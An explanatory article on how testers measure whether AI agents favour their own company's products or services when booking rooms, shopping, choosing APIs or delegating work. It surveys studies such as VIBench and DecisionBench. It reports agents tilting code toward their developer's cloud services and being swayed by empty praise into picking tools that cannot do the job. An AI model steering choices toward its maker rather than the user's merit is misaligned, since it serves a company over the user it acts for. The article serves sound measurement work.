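# Testing whether AI agents favour their own company's products when they buy, book or choose tools

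## What a self-preferencing test for agents is

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like search a shop, fill in a booking form or add code to a project. The companies that build and run agents often also sell other things, such as hotel rooms, household goods, cloud storage or access to their own models. A self-preferencing test measures whether an agent chooses its own company's product more often than the product's merit to the user justifies. Testers run the test in a sandbox, a controlled copy of a shop, booking site or code repository where the agent's actions have no real effects.

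Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a double room in Lisbon for two nights, under €150 a night. Two rooms fit the request, with the same price, guest rating, distance from the station and cancellation terms. The company that runs the agent sells one of them (the first-party option) and another company sells the other (the rival option). The traveller has no reason to prefer either. If the agent books its own company's room about half the time over many such requests, ownership has made no visible difference. If it books that room two times in three, something is influencing the choice, though not necessarily ownership. The room may have been listed first, or its seller may have a name that models tend to pick regardless of which company runs them. Most of the work in designing a test goes into ruling out these other explanations.

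### Whose product, and what else could favour it

An agent's "own company" can mean the developer, which trained the model, or the deployer, which offers the agent to users. Anthropic is both when a programmer uses Claude Code, its coding agent. A travel agency that runs an assistant on another company's model is only the deployer. In the Lisbon case, the room belongs to the deployer.

The two companies also influence the agent in different ways. A developer's training can leave a preference in the model itself. A deployer works mostly through the wrapper, the software around the model: a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), a tool list, skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and defaults. A bought-in model usually has no information about whose agent it is unless the wrapper provides it. A tester therefore has to record both companies and,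 ideally, run the same model with and without its wrapper. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, a report on coding agents, includes such a comparison for a Claude model.

Self-preferencing means choosing or ranking a first-party option above a rival for a reason other than its merit to the user. Paid sponsorship can produce the same bookings from a different cause. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) studied online travel agencies whose assistants earn a commission on each booking. The commission rate varies by hotel, and the agency need not own any of them. Liu showed a simulated traveller the same travel bundle twice, once with a sales message from a commission-aware agent and once with a bare factual description. In the main configuration, acceptance was 7.7 percentage points higher with the sales message. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models recommended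 a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator's instructions gently pushed them to. Both experiments varied a commercial incentive or instruction, but neither set a company's own product against a rival's.

In economics, the boundary between self-preferencing and similar favouritism is not entirely firm. Ormosi, of the Center for Competition Policy, has questioned whether a definition tied to common ownership is too narrow, since a company can also profit from favouring a business it does not own. Separating the two kinds of favouritism still helps with measurement, because a tester has to know which variable to change.

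Self-preferencing can also be confused with a general preference for a brand. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models real search results for shopping, accommodation and scholarly papers, and compared items that met the same requirements. Ten of the twelve models favoured items from Booking.com, while half of them avoided Expedia. All twelve favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. None of the models comes from a hotel site or a supermarket chain. If Booking.com had been running one of these agents, a careless test would have reported a preference that most models share as self-preferencing.

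### Where the idea comes from

Competition economists developed the concept of self-preferencing for platforms that run a marketplace and also sell in it. Google offers Google Maps beside other companies' maps, and Amazon lists Amazon Basics beside other sellers' goods. Caro de Sousa (2020) notes in *What Shall We Do About Self-Preferencing?* that companies normally promote their own products, which can be efficient, and that concern arises when a dominant company does so in a related market. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from third parties, so applying the rule depends largely on what counts as similar.

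Two studies of Amazon show how much. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had 184 frequent shoppers install a browser extension that recorded 228,281 search results. Within a given search, Amazon's own brands ranked about six places higher than other products. Part of that gap reflected lower prices and more reviews, and it shrank to just under four places after the economists controlled for these and other visible features. The same regression also estimated the size of the two confusions above. Sponsored products ranked about six and a half places higher, and well-known brands, whoever owned them, ranked less than one place higher, a difference the economists could not distinguish from zero.

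The same economists reached a different conclusion in a later field experiment, marked as preliminary. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2024) found no evidence that Amazon favoured its own brands. The experiment hid some products from some shoppers at random, which moved the remaining products up the page. If Amazon had ranked its brands higher than they deserved, shoppers would be expected to choose them less often than other products at the same rank, but they did not. Amazon's brands still ranked above products that looked similar, which the economists attribute to Amazon having information about what shoppers want that outsiders cannot see. Anyone studying a live platform from outside has this difficulty. A sandbox avoids it because the tester writes the options and so knows everything that distinguishes them.

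### The definition in symbols

Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, turns the legal idea into a counterfactual: would the choice change if only ownership changed? He borrows the machinery of algorithmic fairness, where researchers ask whether a decision about a person would have differed had the person belonged to another group. For each offer, let

- A be ownership (1 if the offer belongs to the platform or the agent's provider, 0 if not),
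- X be its features, such as price, rating and delivery time,
- R be the ranking or action, here the booking,
- Y be the outcome that matters, and Y′ the system's prediction of Y,
- C be the competing offers, with their features and owners.

A system is free of preferencing when R is independent of A once Y′ and C are fixed:

P(R | A = 1, Y′, C) = P(R | A = 0, Y′, C).

If two offers have the same predicted value to the user and face the same competition, they must have the same chance of getting a given place, whoever owns them. The predictions must also be calibrated, meaning that on average they match what would happen if the system gave the offer that place. Otherwise a company could hide favouritism by inflating the predictions for its own goods.

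Haupt's definition lets ownership affect the agent's choice, but only through its effect on Y′. He rejects a rule that would forbid ownership any influence, which the fairness literature calls unawareness, because ownership can change what the user gets. For example, if the agent's company can refund its own bookings at once but has to chase other sellers for refunds, its room is worth more to the traveller even if the two listings read the same. The definition requires an equality, so an agent that disfavoured its own company's products would also fail. To ban only self-preferencing, Haupt replaces the equality with a one-sided inequality.

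Haupt applies the definition directly to consumer agents, where R covers the whole plan: which merchants to consider, which pages to open, what to summarise and what to put in the cart. Favouritism at any one of these points is enough to meet the definition. On a marketplace, Y is the shopper's click or purchase. But when the agent does the buying, its purchase cannot also serve as evidence of merit, so Haupt uses the user's utility or success instead, which is much harder to observe.

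A sandbox gets round the problem by using matched options: options made equal in everything that should matter to the user, so that only ownership differs. If Y′ is the same for both rooms by construction, the condition reduces to

P(agent books room i | do(Aᵢ = 1), X) = P(agent books room i | do(Aᵢ = 0), X),

where "do" means that the tester sets the owner instead of finding out who it is. Everything now rests on how good the match is.

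### Three kinds of task

In a shopping test, the agent chooses a product from a mock store. The store in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent views a screenshot and calls a function that adds one product to the cart. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags, over 500 scenarios per product category.

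Booking tests are much the same, with hotels or flights as the options. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models choose among five invented hotels with randomised price, rating, chain membership, eco-certification and list position. They recorded which hotel each model recommended but did not let it complete a booking. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that, before any hotel appears, an agent may already have chosen a search tool, such as Expedia or Booking.com. The user does not see this choice, and it limits every later option.

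The third kind is tool or API choice. An API is an interface through which one program uses another company's service, and a coding agent that adds translation or file storage to an application has to pick one. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, assembled 20 such situations, each with comparable services from several companies. AI developers own some of the options in this setting, and most of the direct evidence on self-preferencing comes from it. The shopping and booking studies are mainly about sponsorship, position and the source of a listing. They show how to build a test and which other biases it must remove, but they seldom include the agent's own company among the options.

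### The steps of a test

After building the options, a tester has to match them, which takes more care than copying a price from one listing to the other. Information missing from both listings can still skew the choice, because agents may fill it in with assumptions about the seller. Song and colleagues noticed that when a listing omitted the price, agents reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding an identical price to both listings cut the favoured shop's share in all five models they tried, by between 3 and 28 points. In the Lisbon test, a cancellation policy left blank on both listings would therefore not count as a match, because the agent might assume that the company it knows has a better one.

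Testers also need to control for the order of the options. Baig and colleagues found that the first place in the list was worth about $12 a night to a hotel. Allouah and colleagues found that position bias differs between models. The three models they examined closely all preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two. Because testers can't predict the bias, they rotate the list until every option has appeared once in every position, which takes two runs for two rooms.

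The tester then swaps the ownership labels and leaves the rest of each listing alone, so the room that belonged to the agent's company now belongs to the rival, and vice versa. The method resembles the correspondence audits economists use to study discrimination, which send employers equivalent applications under different names. Each pair is run in both orders with both labellings, which gives four runs, the design that Song and colleagues used. The tester has to swap every trace of ownership, including the web address. When Song and colleagues hid all source information and then restored only the address, most of the widening in preference returned in nine of eleven models. Haupt warns of subtler proxies, such as a return policy or delivery method that only the platform offers.

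Each arrangement needs more than one run because a model can give different answers to the same request. Catal and colleagues generated five outputs for every task. But repeats of the same task resemble each other, so counting them as independent overstates the precision of the result. The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap, in which the analyst redraws whole tasks at random, with all their repeats, thousands of times and measures how much the estimate varies.

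Finally, the tester reads the choice from the action log, which records what the agent put in the cart, booked or wrote into the code. The agent may recommend something different when it only answers a question, so the tester has to measure recommendations separately. In a shop, the choice is recorded as a single function call. In code, the choice can be ambiguous because one file may call two companies' services. Catal and colleagues gave each company half a point when this happened, and checked their automatic attribution against 400 outputs that two of them had labelled by hand.

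### Compared with what?

The tester uses the log to calculate how often the agent booked the first-party room, say 65 per cent of the time. The tester then subtracts the rate expected from a suitable baseline to get the action-level tilt.

The cheapest baseline is an equal split. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, reason that if K tools can all do the job, an unbiased model picks each with probability 1/K. They measure the departure from this ideal as

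δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|,

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to move to make the split even. The arithmetic needs some care when a company has several entries on the menu. In *DecisionBench* (2026), a model delegates work to others in a pool of 11, and if its own company has k models in the pool, the chance rate is (k − 1)/(11 − 1), as the model cannot delegate to itself.

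An equal split is a poor guide to how a model with no bias towards its own company's products would choose, because models concentrate their choices even when ownership isn't being tested. In a study that was not about ownership, Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven models on groups of five interchangeable APIs from a public marketplace. They found values of δ between 0.25 and 0.37 after rotating the order. A test that uses only an equal share, 1/K, as its baseline would count some of this concentration as favouritism whenever the popular option happened to be first-party.

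To correct for this, the tester gives the same tasks to a non-affiliated control, a model with no tie to any of the options, and subtracts the rate at which the control picks the company's product. This is essentially how Catal and colleagues score their models. One of their tasks, passing messages between programs, shows why the control matters. Every model they tested wrote code for Google's service except the Amazon models, which wrote code for Amazon's. A Google model looks strongly biased on this task when compared with an equal split between the options, but it chooses Google's service no more often than the controls do. The Amazon models choose Amazon's service far more often than the controls do.

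Control models differ from the tested model in more than affiliation, including in their training data, so part of any gap may have another cause. A control may also be only partly independent of the company being tested. Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft's services because of a partnership that the two companies amended during the study.

The third baseline is the same model with the labels swapped, which holds training data, ability and habits constant. The swap measures the effect of a name, but a name may also influence models from unrelated companies. Song and colleagues swapped the displayed sources of shopping items between favoured and disfavoured sites, and the same item gained between 19 and 65 points from the favoured name, depending on the model. Swapping labels only on an affiliated model therefore cannot show whether it favours its own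 company or simply a well-known name. The most convincing design runs the swap on both affiliated and unaffiliated models and compares the effects. If the company's name helps a room by 30 points with the company's own agent and by 28 with another company's agent, affiliation has contributed very little.

### A worked example

All the numbers that follow are invented. An affiliated agent (one whose model comes from the company that sells the first-party room) faces the Lisbon choice 200 times, with order and labels balanced, and books the first-party room in 130 trials. A non-affiliated control faces the same 200 trials and books that room in 100. The rates are 65 and 50 per cent, so the tilt is +15 points. Treating the trials as independent, its standard error is

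√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9 points. A 95 per cent interval runs from roughly +5 to +25. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but the data leave its size quite uncertain.

The tilt depends as much on the control as on the affiliated agent. If the control had booked the first-party room 120 times, the tilt would have been +5 with a standard error of 4.8, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though the affiliated agent had behaved exactly the same.

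The first-party bookings can be broken down by room in the same way. Call the rooms A and B, and let each be first-party in half the trials. Suppose the agent's 130 first-party bookings consist of 80 out of 100 when A was first-party and 50 out of 100 when B was. Room A is evidently more attractive for some other reason, perhaps the wording of its description. A tester who always made A first-party would have seen 80 per cent and reported a tilt of 30 points above an equal split, twice the true excess of 15. With the swap, the tester sees that the agent books A 80 times with the company's label and 50 times without it. This difference is also 30 points, but it is correct because it compares bookings with and without the label, instead of comparing them with an equal split. Figures from the two scales need converting before anyone compares them.

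The standard error of 4.9 points was calculated assuming 200 independent trials. If the trials were instead 40 different requests repeated five times each, and the repeats had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be three times as large (1 + 4 × 0.5). If the two models' results were independent of each other, the standard error would rise to about 8.5 points and the interval would run from about −2 to +32, which includes zero. Narrowing it much would require more distinct requests, because more repeats of the same 40 would add very little information.

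## The view that agents favour the company behind them

On one view, the bias that these tests look for is real and comes from the model. Given several services that would do the same job, a model picks its developer's more often than a neutral model would, and the bias grows when the model works as an agent. The main evidence comes from VIBench, the benchmark that Catal and colleagues built to test coding models. They call the effect vertical integration bias, after the economists' term for one company owning more than one stage of production. Here, one company supplies both the model that writes the code and the service that the code calls. The choice can be hard to reverse, because code written for one company's cloud usually needs rewriting before it works with another's.

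### What the models had to build

Each of VIBench's 20 Python scenarios is a job that programmers commonly leave to an outside service, such as logging users in, translating text, storing files or searching error logs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba each sell a documented service for all 20, and IBM sells one for 18.

Each scenario has four subtasks, for a total of 80. In the messaging scenario, for example, the model writes code to publish an event, read a message, set failed messages aside and publish a batch. Catal and colleagues first tested direct generation, in which the model writes its code in a single response, without tools. They worded each request in three ways: a plain description, a half-written program with gaps to fill, and a description followed by a list of suitable services in random order. Every version required an outside service, but none stated a preference for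 any supplier. In total, 13 models produced 15,600 pieces of code.

In the agentic version, the model has tools and builds a repository of ten files in an empty, isolated folder. Four files match the four subtasks, so the researchers could compare the two settings file by file. Two more hold helper code, and the last four do jobs that don't depend on the supplier chosen earlier. In the messaging scenario, these files summarise the results, check messages for unsafe content, translate them and store a record. Each model built 200 repositories.

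Ten of the 13 models have a tie to one of the five companies. The other three (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast) have no known tie and serve as controls. Three of the ten affiliated models lacked the tool-use abilities the agentic runs required, so only seven appear in both settings. The study includes no Anthropic model.

### From code to a score

A program assigns each file to a company by searching for names associated with it, such as a software library or a web address. A file that imports boto3, Amazon's Python library, counts for Amazon. In the hand check of 400 outputs, the two researchers agreed on 93 per cent. They resolved their disagreements, used the labels to correct the program's rules, and found that the corrected rules matched 99 per cent of the labels. That figure slightly overstates the program's accuracy because the researchers used the same labels to correct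 the rules and to check them. However, the remaining errors could create a false appearance of favouritism only if they were distributed unevenly across models.

The tilt of model m is then

tilt(m) = Σₛ w(m, s) × [p(m, s) − c(m, s)],

where

- p(m, s) is the share of the model's outputs in scenario s that use its own company's service,
- c(m, s) is the share of the controls' outputs in that scenario that use the same company's service,
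- w(m, s) is the fraction of the model's outputs that come from scenario s.

Each scenario contributes a similar number of outputs, so the result is close to a plain average over the 20 scenarios. In direct generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 47.0 per cent of the time and the controls used them 28.2 per cent of the time, a tilt of +18.8 points. In the agentic runs, the shares were 71.4 and 32.2 per cent, a tilt of +39.2 points. Catal and colleagues measure amplification as the agentic tilt minus the direct tilt, which is +20.4 points for this model. For the agentic tilt, they count only the four files that match the subtasks and leave out later files and helper files.

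The agentic runs exclude the gap-filling requests but the direct score includes them, so the two settings don't match perfectly. Removing those requests from the direct score would raise the amplification for both Google models, both OpenAI models and Amazon's Nova Pro, so the mismatch doesn't explain their results.

### What the models chose

The table gives each model's tilt in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The last column shows the results of repeating the agentic test in a second runtime (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its steps).

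| Model (affiliation) | Direct | Agentic | Agentic, second runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 (13.9 to 23.5) | +39.2 (33.7 to 44.4) | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 (−8.5 to −0.4) | +16.3 (11.0 to 21.7) | +8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI/Microsoft) | +0.5 (−2.8 to 3.8) | +6.9 (2.5 to 11.1) | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI/Microsoft) | +7.9 (4.5 to 11.4) | +18.2 (13.6 to 22.6) | +14.5 |
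| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.1) | +30.8 (24.8 to 36.8) | +22.9 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 (−17.3 to −10.3) | not run | not run |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 (1.9 to 4.1) | +2.4 (0.3 to 4.6) | +0.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | +2.6 (1.4 to 3.8) | not run | not run |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.6) | +3.3 (0.8 to 5.9) | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | +3.1 (1.6 to 4.6) | not run | not run |

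In direct generation, six of the ten affiliated models favoured their own company by a statistically significant margin, two leaned significantly the other way, and two showed no detectable tilt. On average, the ten models favoured their own company by only about 3 points. Affiliation alone predicts little here, as Amazon's two models show. Nova Pro favoured Amazon, but Nova-2 Lite wrote code for Google in 45 per cent of its outputs and for Amazon in 12 per cent.

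The agentic results are much more consistent. All seven models favoured their own company, and their average tilt rose from about 5 points in direct generation to about 17. The increase was significant for every model except Granite 4.0 H Small. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from slightly avoiding Google's services to clearly favouring them. These results are the best support for the view, particularly because the five larger tilts reappeared in the second runtime. The two small ones, for IBM and Alibaba, almost disappeared there.

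The IBM and Alibaba figures are hard to judge in percentage points because few models choose either company. Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's services in 3.2 per cent of direct outputs, compared with only 0.2 per cent for the controls. Nearly all of that difference arose when the prompt listed IBM among the options.

The intervals in the agentic column are probably too narrow. Catal and colleagues computed them by resampling individual repositories, which treats several attempts at the same scenario as independent evidence. The intervals describe these 20 scenarios reasonably well but understate how much the result might change with 20 different ones. The two Gemini models were also a generation old by the time of the study. *DecisionBench*, which fixed its list of models in April 2026, already used their successors.

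### How much depends on the controls

The three controls differ. In direct generation, Mistral Large 3 chose Google's services 33.7 per cent of the time and Grok-4.1 Fast 18.9 per cent. Models from rival companies such as Amazon and IBM can serve as an extra check because they have no tie to Google. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Google 44.7 per cent of the time and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small 41.7 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest tilt towards its own company in direct generation, chose Google only slightly more often, at 47.0 per cent.

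The agentic results hold up better under the same check. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 71.4 per cent of the time, against at most 41.8 per cent for models without a tie to Google. Nova Pro chose Amazon 53.1 per cent of the time, against at most 28.4 per cent for models without a tie to Amazon. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose their own company's services more often than any outside model did, but by smaller margins. Nova-2 Lite, the outside model that chose Google most often in direct generation, wasn't included in these runs. Granite 4.0 H Small was, and its share for Google fell to 18.3 per cent.

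GPT-5.4 fails this check. It chose Microsoft's services slightly less often as an agent (26.8 per cent) than in direct generation (27.7 per cent). Its tilt grew only because the controls' share for Microsoft fell from 27.2 to 19.9 per cent, and Mistral Large 3 accounted for more than half of that fall. This is weaker evidence of favouritism than the results for the two Gemini models and Nova Pro, which chose their own company's services more often as agents than in direct generation.

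The controls may also favour their own companies. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI all sell access to their own models, and some scenarios call for a hosted language model. If a control picks its own company's model in one of these scenarios, it lowers the baseline for the five cloud companies, which makes the affiliated models look more biased. The published averages don't separate these scenarios from the rest, so the size of this effect is unknown.

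### Listing the alternatives

If a tilt came only from forgetting that alternatives exist, listing suppliers in the prompt should remove it. In direct generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tilt fell from +30.9 points with a plain request to −3.5 with the list, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In agentic runs, however, the same model's tilt was +39.3 points without the list and +39.1 with it. Nova Pro's agentic tilt fell from +51.0 to +10.6 points with the list. All seven models still favoured their own company in agentic runs with a list, so forgetting alternatives can't be the whole explanation.

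A supplier's position in the list mattered about as much as the largest effects of affiliation. In a follow-up test, agents chose their own company's service 67.3 per cent of the time when it came first and 30.2 per cent when it came last. The main runs shuffled the order, so position doesn't explain the preferences in the table.

When Catal and colleagues removed the company's own service from the list, agents used it only 0.7 per cent of the time, even though the prompt allowed any suitable supplier. This limits how strong a preference the data can support, because the models leaned towards their own company's service when it was on the list but very rarely sought it out.

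### Favour towards which company?

VIBench's main agentic runs used OpenCode, an open-source runtime that works with models from many companies. The benchmark therefore measures whether models favour their developers, but not what a deployer's wrapper adds. Its results don't measure the behaviour of products such as Claude Code or Codex, which other experiments have examined directly.

OpenAI's affiliation runs through Microsoft, so 17 of the 20 services counted as its own are purely Microsoft products, such as Azure Blob Storage. Only three feature OpenAI's own models: text embeddings (numerical representations of text), a hosted language model and a platform for managing models. In most scenarios, then, the OpenAI results show favour towards a business partner rather than its own products. The overall case doesn't depend on these results, because without the two OpenAI models, a significant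 positive tilt remains in five of the other eight in direct generation and in all five that ran as agents.

A larger gap is that VIBench records which supplier the code uses but not whether the code works. If Gemini writes more reliable code for Google's services than for Amazon's, a user may be better off when it chooses Google, and that choice would not be self-preferencing in the sense used here. The services are also comparable but not fully matched, because they differ in popularity, maturity and exact behaviour. Catal and colleagues accept this limit and warn against reading their results as evidence of intent or of causal self-preferencing. A developer could produce the same pattern unintentionally, for instance by training a model on more of its own documentation.

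### Later files and the habit of copying

To test whether an early choice spreads through a repository, the researchers took the runs in which the first file used the affiliated company's service and measured how much of the code in the four later files also used that company. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first file used Google's services in 149 of 197 runs with an identifiable supplier, and Google's share of the later files in those 149 runs was 90.3 per cent. The affiliated company's share was 79.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66.1 for Nova Pro, 58.8 for GPT-5.4 and 51.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but from only nine runs, with an interval from 44 to 100.

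An agent that keeps to one supplier may be serving the user, whichever supplier it started with. A programmer who already has a Google Cloud account often has good reason to use it again, because a second supplier means another account, another set of credentials and another bill. To separate this from favouritism, a tester would need to know how often Gemini stays with Amazon after starting with Amazon. Catal and colleagues report persistence only for runs that began with the model's own company, so their figure of 90.3 per cent shows that the models usually stayed with that company, but not that affiliation made them more likely to stay.

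Agents do copy what they find in existing code. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested this in 5,625 trials with two Claude models in Claude Code and two OpenAI models in Codex. The agents had to add a function to a small web application where two ways of writing the code would work equally well, such as making an identifier a number or a piece of text. When the researchers removed all the relevant examples, the agents chose the same default in 359 of 360 trials. When the researchers supplied six existing functions that all did the opposite, the agents abandoned their default in 359 of 360 trials. The task did ask them to follow the existing code's conventions. In four real open-source projects, where the researchers gave no guidance about the choice, agents followed the nearby pattern for handling errors in all 945 successful trials that could be classified.

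Copying makes the files in each repository more uniform, but it doesn't by itself change a company's average share, so it can't alone explain the larger tilt in VIBench's agentic runs. Suppose a model picks Google for the first of four files in 30 per cent of runs and always copies its first choice into the other three. All four files then use Google in 30 per cent of runs and none do in the other 70 per cent, so Google's overall share is still 30 per cent. Copying would raise a company's average share only if models stuck to their own company's service more firmly than to a rival's.

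The published figures give little sign that the tilt built up as the repository grew, at least across the four files that determine it. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 75.6 per cent of first files and 71.4 per cent of all four, and for the other six models the two figures differ by less than four points, so the tilt was already there in the first file. An agent may plan the whole repository before writing any of it, which would give an early advantage to a company with a service for every part of the plan. This could explain why agentic runs differ from direct generation, but VIBench didn't test it.

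Copying is a more plausible explanation for the persistence in the later files, though the evidence for it doesn't apply directly. Zhu and colleagues found that agents followed three examples from the same part of the application in 96 per cent of trials, but three from a neighbouring part in only 4 per cent. The 4 per cent figure may understate the influence of VIBench's first file on the later ones. The later files do a different job from the first, which seems closer to the neighbouring case, but Zhu's neighbouring examples competed with closer ones that did the opposite. VIBench's later files had no competing examples, and a distant example may have more influence when it is the only one available. The experiments also tested coding style, where an agent loses nothing by switching, rather than the choice of supplier.

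VIBench's results may apply less to existing projects. The benchmark starts with an empty folder, which gives the model's own preference the most influence. An agent that joins a project already built on Amazon's services would probably keep using them, whichever company made the agent. Written instructions have an even stronger effect than existing code. When Zhu and colleagues put a rule in the file that coding agents read at startup, the agents successfully departed from the existing pattern in 117 of 120 trials, up from none of 120. If agents treat the choice of supplier like coding style, a company could largely prevent an agent from favouring its maker's products by naming its own supplier in that file.

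Neither study ran the experiment that would separate copying from favouritism. A tester could set up half the repositories with a Google service and half with an Amazon one, then give both sets to a Google model, an Amazon model and a control. If agents only copy, all three should keep whichever service they find. If affiliation also matters, the Google model should switch away from Amazon more often than from Google, and that difference should be larger than the control's.

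### Handing work to another model

Agents can also favour their developer when they pass work to other models, since such calls normally earn money for the company whose model receives them. *DecisionBench* recorded these choices while 11 models worked on questions that require research, simulated customer-service conversations and tasks that involve calling software functions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each had two models in the pool, so a model from one of these companies would choose the other model from its own company 10 per cent of the time if it picked at random from the ten candidates.

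GPT-5.5 chose GPT-5.4 for 19 of its 52 delegations, 3.65 times the 10 per cent rate expected by chance. If the 52 choices were independent, a 95 per cent interval for the true share would run from about 25 to 50 per cent, well above 10 per cent. They probably weren't independent, because a model could delegate up to ten times within one task and the researchers ran each condition only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 1.85 is based on even fewer delegations, five out of 27. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had ratios of about 1.5, with 594 delegations each. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the other Google model less often than chance, at 0.70 times the expected rate.

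The chance rate assumes that all ten candidates are equally good, but they were not. On the research questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 93 per cent without any information about its peers, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 41. If the models delegated only to get the right answer, Flash would send work to Pro and Pro would rarely send work to Flash, which is roughly what happened. Models from other companies also sent a disproportionate share of their work to Google's and Anthropic's models. Gemini 3 Flash's ratio of 1.48 could therefore be due entirely to Pro's ability, and Anthropic's neutral score might even mask a bias against its own models.

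A non-affiliated control would account for differences in quality, as it does in VIBench. For GPT-5.5, that control would be how often other companies' models chose GPT-5.4 for similar work, but *DecisionBench* calculates its ratios against an equal split. Quality is a less obvious explanation for GPT-5.5's choices than for Gemini 3 Flash's, because the researchers placed GPT-5.4 in a lower tier than GPT-5.5. Price doesn't explain them well either, since several other models in the pool cost less per token. GPT-5.5 is therefore the most likely case of a real preference in these data, though its ratio depends on 19 choices of a single model.

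## The view that familiarity and listings explain the tilt

Another explanation is that these choices depend mostly on familiarity and listings rather than ownership. Language models concentrate on a few options even when their developers gain nothing from it. Training makes a model more familiar with some names than others, and the wording and order of a list also affect what it picks. If a first-party option is well known or well described, both its own company's agent and other companies' agents will choose it often.

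Speech recognition shows how misleading a raw share can be. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 by having them write code for common programming jobs. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6 per cent of its responses, although its developer competes with Google. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the largest tilt in VIBench, used its own company's services less often than that.

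### Favourites among interchangeable tools

To measure these preferences, Blankenstein and colleagues needed tools that did the same job. They started with a catalogue of services from RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs, and chose common tasks such as translation and weather forecasting. For each task, a program found the services with the most similar descriptions, and GPT-4 flagged any that couldn't do the job. The researchers then checked the groups by hand and ended up with ten groups of five APIs. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five APIs could handle, and the researchers removed any request that favoured one supplier. Each model received every request five times, with the list rotated so that each API came first once.

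The researchers then calculated two scores. API bias is the departure δ from an even split in how often the model chose each API. Position bias uses the same formula for how often it chose each place in the list. Rotating the list separates the two biases. With five options, a model that always picks the same API gets the maximum API bias, 0.8, and a position bias of zero, because that API appears once in every place. A model that always picks the first place gets an API bias of zero and a position bias of 0.8.

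The average of the API bias and position bias scores was between 0.33 and 0.38 for six of the seven models and 0.25 for Qwen3 235B. Blankenstein and colleagues infer that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the selection probability would have to move to make the choices even. That slightly overstates the preference for particular tools, because half of the score measures position. Models generally relied more on position when they had no clear favourite. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had the lowest API bias and the highest position bias (0.50).

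Most of the models also tended to pick and avoid the same APIs: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, had less in common with the rest. The first five models come from competing developers, so affiliation is unlikely to explain why they favoured the same small suppliers.

### What the wording of a listing adds

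The best predictor of an API's popularity was how closely its description resembled the user's request. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, a result that could easily be due to chance. Length, readability, number of parameters and promotional words predicted little. Together, the seven features tested explained 14 per cent of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39 per cent in ToolLLaMA's, so most of the preference was unexplained.

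Blankenstein and colleagues also changed the listings directly. When they replaced the descriptions and parameter text with random characters, 45 per cent of Gemini's selection probability shifted to different APIs. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. The models' choices became even less balanced without meaningful text, so a tester can't remove this kind of bias by hiding the descriptions.

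Changing only the wording of a tool's description can greatly affect how often a model chooses it. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested praise that makes no checkable claim, such as calling a forecast tool "world-class". Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call one of two tools whose descriptions were assembled from the same set of phrases. Adding four kinds of praise at once raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as adding one superlative. When the two descriptions were identical, the tool listed first had a share about 72 points higher than the second.

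Praise also led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. In one case, the user needed to handle a 300 MB file, but the praised tool had a 5 MB limit. Across four applications with numerical limits like this, nano chose the inadequate tool in 16 per cent of trials without praise and 51 per cent with it. Neither model chose a tool that lacked the required region or language. Wang describes the main results as provisional until independent raters finish checking the phrases.

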